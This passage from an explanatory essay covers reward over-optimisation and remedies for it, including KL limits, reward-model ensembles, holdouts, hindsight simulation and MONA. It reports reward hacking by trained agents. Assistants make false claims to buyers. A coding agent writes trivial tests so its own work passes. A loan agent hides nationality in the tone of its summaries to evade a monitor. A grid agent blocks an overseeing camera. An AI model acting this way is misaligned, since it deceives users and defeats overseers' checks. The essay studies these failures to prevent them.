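An obvious remedy is to update the surrogate with data on what the system does now. For the streaming service, this works less well than it might seem. Suppose the notifications add 0.6 return days for everyone and leave retention unchanged at 77%. A year later, the service fits a new index to its subscribers and gets

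$$0.47 + 0.02 \times \text{hours} + 0.05 \times \text{return days}$$

The average forecast is right again, because the constant has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47. The weight on return days is still 0.05, since subscribers who come back more often than others are still more likely to stay. If the service doubles the notifications, the new index will forecast another gain of 3 points.

Refitting a reward model is more direct, because evaluators can compare a response that uses the new trick with one that doesn't. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tended to decline over repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and the policy, although each round helped less than the last. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the optimisation could go, and policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from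 early over-optimisation.

That study used a controlled benchmark in which the new labels reflected the true preferences. Williams and colleagues also collected fresh feedback on the latest model in every round, but the gaming grew worse. Fresh ratings correct a reward model that mispredicts its evaluators' ratings, but they only reinforce the mistake when the evaluators themselves can't see that the booking failed.

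### Limits on policy change

Developers commonly limit how far training may move a policy from its starting point. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each output. Picking the best of 100 responses gives a KL divergence of about 3.6 from the starting policy.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on this distance had much the same effect as stopping training early. It prevented the later decline in the true score but didn't raise the score reached at any given distance. A developer therefore needs to know where to stop, and can't find the peak without measuring the true score.

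Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't help, so the limit should grow only with the logarithm of the data. If $p = 1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by about 8%. The predicted pattern fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the evaluator. But the same model supplied both the training labels and the final score. The result therefore concerns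 how well comparisons reveal what evaluators prefer, and leaves open whether those preferences lead to good outcomes.

A KL limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times, and a faulty reward model scores that answer 1,000 and others around zero. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues searched one reward model for such answers and found none worth exploiting. A policy that gave the highest-scoring answer 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.

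At Meta, every run had a KL penalty, but the strongly optimised model still learned to say goodbye too often. Lowering the weight on hearts worked better. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the share of responses with "bye" still nearly tripled.

### Several surrogates

Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's site, can expose clickbait. This protection weakens once a system optimises both surrogates, because time on the site can also increase for reasons other than interest, such as a slow checkout page.

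The equivalent for reward models is an *ensemble*, a group of models that score each response together. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this approach, which can work because averaging reduces the error that selection would otherwise favor. If the service averages four indices whose errors are independent, the top-scoring page of 100 is worth about 2.2 instead of 1.8. If all four share the same error, it is still worth 1.8. Reward models trained on the same immediate ratings share the errors caused by what the evaluators couldn't see.

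Correcting a known fault in a surrogate does not always help. Reward models often favour long answers, and developers can penalise length to offset this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this penalty did not reduce over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, and might have made it worse.

Williams and colleagues added a second judge, a language model that removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to detect. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's benchmark scores.

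Adding a signal can also weaken the influence of a better one, which OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o. Han and colleagues suggest that it would be safer to count hearts only when a response already has a high helpfulness score. A cheerful goodbye then couldn't make up for an unhelpful answer, though they haven't tested this.

### Long-term holdouts

None of these remedies measures the long-term outcome, but a holdout does. If the streaming service withholds the notifications from a random group for a year, it can compare retention between the groups and will find that the forecast gain of 3 points did not occur. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes only about 3,100 people per group, because the forecast error is so large. Confirming a gain of 0.1 points would take about 2.8 million per group. A company that can't validate every small improvement can still check for severe gaming of the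 surrogate, and it makes sense to start with the changes that have the largest forecast gains.

The best evidence for holdouts is that long-running tests at Facebook and YouTube found effects that had changed sign. Holdout results are harder to interpret when the system keeps learning. Sigerson and colleagues note that an algorithm changes with the data it collects even if engineers leave it alone, so after a year the comparison covers a series of policies. The latest of these may have been in use for only a month.

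A holdout also corrects a surrogate only towards the outcome it records. The sycophantic GPT-4o brought people back more often in the short test, and nobody knows whether a year-long test of return visits would have reversed that result. To detect flattery, OpenAI would have needed a later measurement that flattery couldn't easily raise, such as whether people who acted on the model's advice were glad they had after seeing the results.

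## Ratings after the consequences, and approval before them

People can usually judge advice better after following it than when they first receive it, but waiting for the real consequences would delay every round of training. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They call this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), which is different from hindsight credit assignment.

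### What each rating measures

Before the television arrives, a buyer can only rate her expectations. Let $s$ be the facts she doesn't know yet, such as the resolution of the screen, and let $U(s)$ be the benefit she will get from her decision if those facts are true. Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages of this benefit, which in simplified form are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b}[\,U(s)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[\,U(s)\,]$$

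Here $b$ is the buyer's belief at the end of the chat, and $P$ is the prediction of a *world model*, a program that simulates what happens next. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by changing the buyer's belief, but it can change the hindsight value only by changing what she does.

Suppose a buyer gets a benefit of 1 from an 8K television, −1 from any other television, and 0 from buying nothing. The shop has no 8K televisions.

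| What the assistant tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the sets is 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One of them is 8K, and she is 90% sure it's true | Buys it | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |

Training on immediate ratings rewards the false claim, and training on hindsight ratings penalises it.

This still works when the world model makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the assistant's words. If it gets the resolution wrong 20% of the time, the false claim scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which is still worse than 0. But if the world model's prompt includes the conversation and its predictions follow the assistant's claims, the false claim scores well again. Developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

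A simulation also has to stop at some point, and Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after $N$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per week, a one-year simulation could still miss up to 59% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. The proof covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the evaluator sees the true events until then.

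### From advice to rating

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models as advisers, mainly in a simulated shop. For each chat, a program made up three products with eight features each. The assistant saw the full list, but the customer had to ask about it. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, acted as both the customer and the world model. Each comparison in the training data came from the same four steps:

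1. The customer says which feature she needs, and the assistant gives advice.
2. She buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model shows her whether her purchase has the feature.
4. She compares the service with that of another shop and picks the better one.

The researchers left out the third step when training on immediate ratings. The customer learns only about the product she chose under *partial hindsight*, and about all of the products under *oracle hindsight*. The researchers then trained the assistant on 10,000 comparisons, with either PPO or DPO.

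Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer did with a utility score. The utility was −1 if she bought a product without the required feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best choice scored 1. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

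| Training | Immediate rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to please nearly everyone while leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO did more damage than DPO, possibly because it keeps generating and scoring new answers and so found more ways to raise the rating. One would expect more damage when a program optimises a flawed surrogate harder.

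Hindsight training made the advice only somewhat useful. If each feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, about 70% of the chats include a suitable product, and a perfect adviser would reach a utility of about 0.7. The smaller world model was the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. Utility was still positive with it, so the method seems to tolerate some error.

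Training in the shop also affected other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings but was 58% after hindsight training. Liang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

### The study with people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama 3 assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from those choices.

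| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test of immediate ratings would have found no real difference between these assistants, though one of them was harming customers. The reported averages and standard deviations of utility imply that about half of the people who used the first assistant bought a product without the feature they needed, compared with between 6% and 15% of those who used the second.

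Real people also seem to have been harder to please than the simulated customers. In the simulation, the Llama 2 assistant trained on immediate ratings scored the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, while people gave the Llama 3 version 3.74. The models differ, so this comparison is rough.

Liang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the differences in hindsight ratings and utility, but these are probably too small. The assistants' answers came from a prepared set, so ten people in the same scenario are likely to have read much the same text, which makes the study closer to ten independent tests of each assistant than to a hundred.

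### Consequences that hindsight leaves out

All the training feedback came from a language model. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. That result would occur about one time in ten even if the true agreement rate were only 80%. The participants also chose between shops based on the conversations, so the check provides little information about how people feel after a bad purchase.

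The consequences in the main study were mild and quick. A typical participant finished in under five minutes, and the only consequence was a message about a product nobody had paid for. A missing feature is easy to simulate because the product list shows whether the product has it. Simulating whether someone still likes the television after a year would be much harder.

People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Suppose the shop has a suitable television, but the assistant says it doesn't. The customer leaves with a utility of 0 when she could have had 1, and since she never finds out, her second rating may be as high as her first. Hindsight ratings of this kind can therefore discourage an assistant from causing bad purchases but not from preventing good ones.

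Buyers can miss out in a similar way. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, priced at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told her the $950 one was the only suitable model, so she bought it. Its racks were adjustable, and partial hindsight would not have shown her that she could have saved $180. Oracle hindsight would have shown her, but outside a simulation people rarely learn about all the products they didn't buy.

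### Why a simulated outcome is still a surrogate

A rating based on simulated consequences can replace a rating based on real ones only if the simulation includes everything important that the advice changes. This is a form of the surrogacy assumption. Suppose the shop introduces an expensive payment plan that lets customers afford better televisions. If the world model includes the picture quality but not the debt, hindsight ratings rise whenever the assistant recommends the plan. A longer simulation wouldn't help unless it also included the repayments.

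The world model also has to be accurate about the products the trained assistant recommends. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since its words can't affect them. But it can still exploit existing errors. If the world model wrongly treats one cheap brand as 8K, the assistant gets good ratings for recommending it to everyone. RLHS mainly helps with the first of the three questions about surrogates, because it makes the judgement harder to influence. Late outcomes correct the ratings only if someone compares the simulations with real deliveries and returns.

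### Outcomes that have already arrived

For some tasks, developers can train on real outcomes without waiting, because other people have already done the waiting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events such as elections and football results. They took 10,000 questions with known answers and picked a random date for each while it was still open. A 14-billion-parameter language model then saw news headlines from before that date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward was

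$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. A model does best on average by giving its honest estimate. For an event with a 70% chance, an answer of 70% has an average error of 0.21, and an answer of 100% has an average error of 0.30. Apart from some checks for gibberish and missing explanations, nobody's opinion enters the reward, so a forecast gains nothing by sounding convincing.

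The training method can spoil this incentive. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%, for each of many events that have a 90% chance of happening. The 100% forecast scores slightly better nine times out of ten and much worse the tenth time, so its average score is worse. But in a group of two, the division gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their scores differ. The 100% forecast then has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%.

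They tested their models on 1,265 later questions. The best one used another algorithm without the division, trained on about 100,000 additional machine-generated questions, and averaged seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every question | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model | 0.202 |
| The trained model | 0.190 |
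| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1 but was clearly less accurate than the market. Its forecasts still seemed to contain some information that prices lacked. In a simulation, bets based on them cost $433 and made a profit of $52, almost all of it on questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%.

Part of such a gain could come from seeing more text about current events. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) tested this with a control. It ranked pairs of a model's own forecasts by how close they were to the real outcome, trained the model on these rankings, and compared it with a version trained on randomly assigned outcomes. Training on the real outcomes made the model 7 to 10% more accurate than either the control or the original model.

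Later projects have extended the approach. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on outcomes improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.256, a difference too small to mean much. The trained model cost about 5% as much to run. If the scale is the same as in the table, both models did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, so the questions must have been very hard.

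### How the answers leak

An old forecasting question is useful for training only if the model doesn't have access to the answer. The answer can leak through an article that has the wrong date or contains a later update, or through the model's original training data, which may cover the event. A leak during training rewards the model for finding the answer instead of forecasting it, and a leak during testing can make a poor forecaster score well.

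The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, including one about whether a minister will resign before December. That question can have resolved by June only if the minister has already resigned, so a model could learn to answer yes to every question of this type without knowing any politics.

For their test, Turtel and colleagues used only questions that were originally due to close before they collected the data, and made every test forecast later than the last outcome in the training data. They also had another language model look for news that revealed the answer, and dropped any question for which it found some. During training, the model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because it memorised the answers when questions were repeated.

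A developer can avoid most leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that continuously supplies such questions. The agent searches for information and gets its reward when the outcome is known. The reward is therefore delayed again, but with many questions about the near future, some outcomes can arrive every day.

Neither version solves the shop's problem. An election forecast normally doesn't affect the result, so one known outcome is enough to score any forecast. But a shop, like the advertising company, sees results only for the choices it made, so its records don't show how a buyer would have fared after different advice.

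### Approval before the consequences

Hindsight ratings also rely on good results being a sign of good behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward the designer didn't intend, often because an early step makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by passing the later reward back to the early step. An overseer may not notice, since each step can look harmless on its own.

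Their remedy, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), is to stop passing later rewards back. In state $s$, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises the first of these expressions, and a MONA agent learns to maximise the second:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\,v(s')\,] \qquad\qquad r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first contains the value of the next state $s'$, which the agent learns from its own later rewards. In the second, $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, her forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. She gives it without seeing the consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only steps whose purpose she understands.

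In theory, this need not limit the agent much. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under that policy. They also prove that if the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume accurate forecasts.

### The MONA experiments

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model, acting as the overseer, checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered difficult cases. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but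 its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. Both agents had the same sources of reward, but MONA didn't pass the reward for the code back to the tests. (To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer.)

In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. The researchers created the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent received 1 for a rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

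The ordinary agent scored more than that. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, and then to use the tone of the description in its decision. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

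This experiment is better evidence for MONA's short-sighted optimization than for its use of approval. The monitor's penalty was the only form of approval, and the results were much the same when the researchers once accidentally reversed it to reward references to nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the episode when it saw the first one go in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then collect both rewards. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as the designers intended. The approval was important here because without it an agent had to look further ahead to learn the task at all. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which no overseer of a new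 task would have. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do well, though it could still do so without blocking the camera.

The researchers also tried an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so the auction couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

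### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a kind of hindsight on the loan task. They had a fixed model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent still received no reward from its own later decisions, but it quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality in its decisions.

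They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, never on what it led to. They specifically mention Liang and colleagues' method, and argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities it would be safer to use forecasts and deal with sycophancy in other ways.

Their paper ranks six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer forecasts how she would finish the task herself after this step.
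2. She forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes it in a simulation.
6. She uses the real result, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, because a simulated customer decides what to do after the advice. In that setup, an agent may learn to steer the customer into unknowingly completing the hack.

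### What MONA costs

A MONA agent almost always gets less measured reward than an ordinary one, and some of the lost reward may be for good work. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, whose hacks people can usually find and correct. They developed it for systems whose plans nobody can reliably check.

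MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer therefore has to divide the task into steps small enough for her to judge. Even then, the agent has an incentive to make a step look better to her than it is.

In the experiments, the approval came from a formula or a fixed language model, whereas a developer might want to learn it from data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original grid result and tries several learned versions of the approval. The best version led to no observed hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The paper attributes the low rate to too little optimisation in a small pilot study. The absence of hacking isn't very reassuring, because an agent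 that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat.

### Which failures each design leaves

The two designs protect against different failures.

| Failure | With hindsight simulation | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A false promise earns a high rating | Training discourages it if the simulation checks the promise | It remains if the overseer believes the promise |
| An early step makes a later reward easier to get | It remains, and a good result can reward it | Training no longer encourages it |
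| The advice causes harm that nobody simulates or foresees | It remains | It remains |
| The assistant hides a better option | It remains with partial hindsight | Training discourages it if the overseer knows the options |
| Good advice looks bad at first | A good simulated result can reward it | Training discourages it |

A chatbot trained on an immediate rating of each answer already works much like a MONA agent whose overseer is the buyer. The shop's false claim about 8K takes only one step, so MONA would prevent it only if the overseer knew more than the buyer.

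The experiments don't settle which design is better, because each set relies on one signal being right. In the simulated shop, the outcome is correct by definition and only the buyer's forecast can mislead, so waiting for the outcome helps. In the loan task, the outcome reward favours discrimination, so the agent becomes fairer when it can't learn from that reward. A company choosing between the designs has to consider whether the forecast or the result would be easier to fake in its own case. A returned television is hard to fake, for example, but a coding agent that writes its own tests can easily fake a pass.

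An overseer could combine the two approaches by approving each step in advance and later checking her forecasts against the results. Forecasting models trained on resolved questions could help her, but they could also lead her to approve reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues describe this problem with expert forecasters in the loan task. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary's tone, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the summary. A forecaster trained on past rewards could learn to do the same. The overseer would have to remove the hacked successes from its training data, which she could do only if she recognised them.
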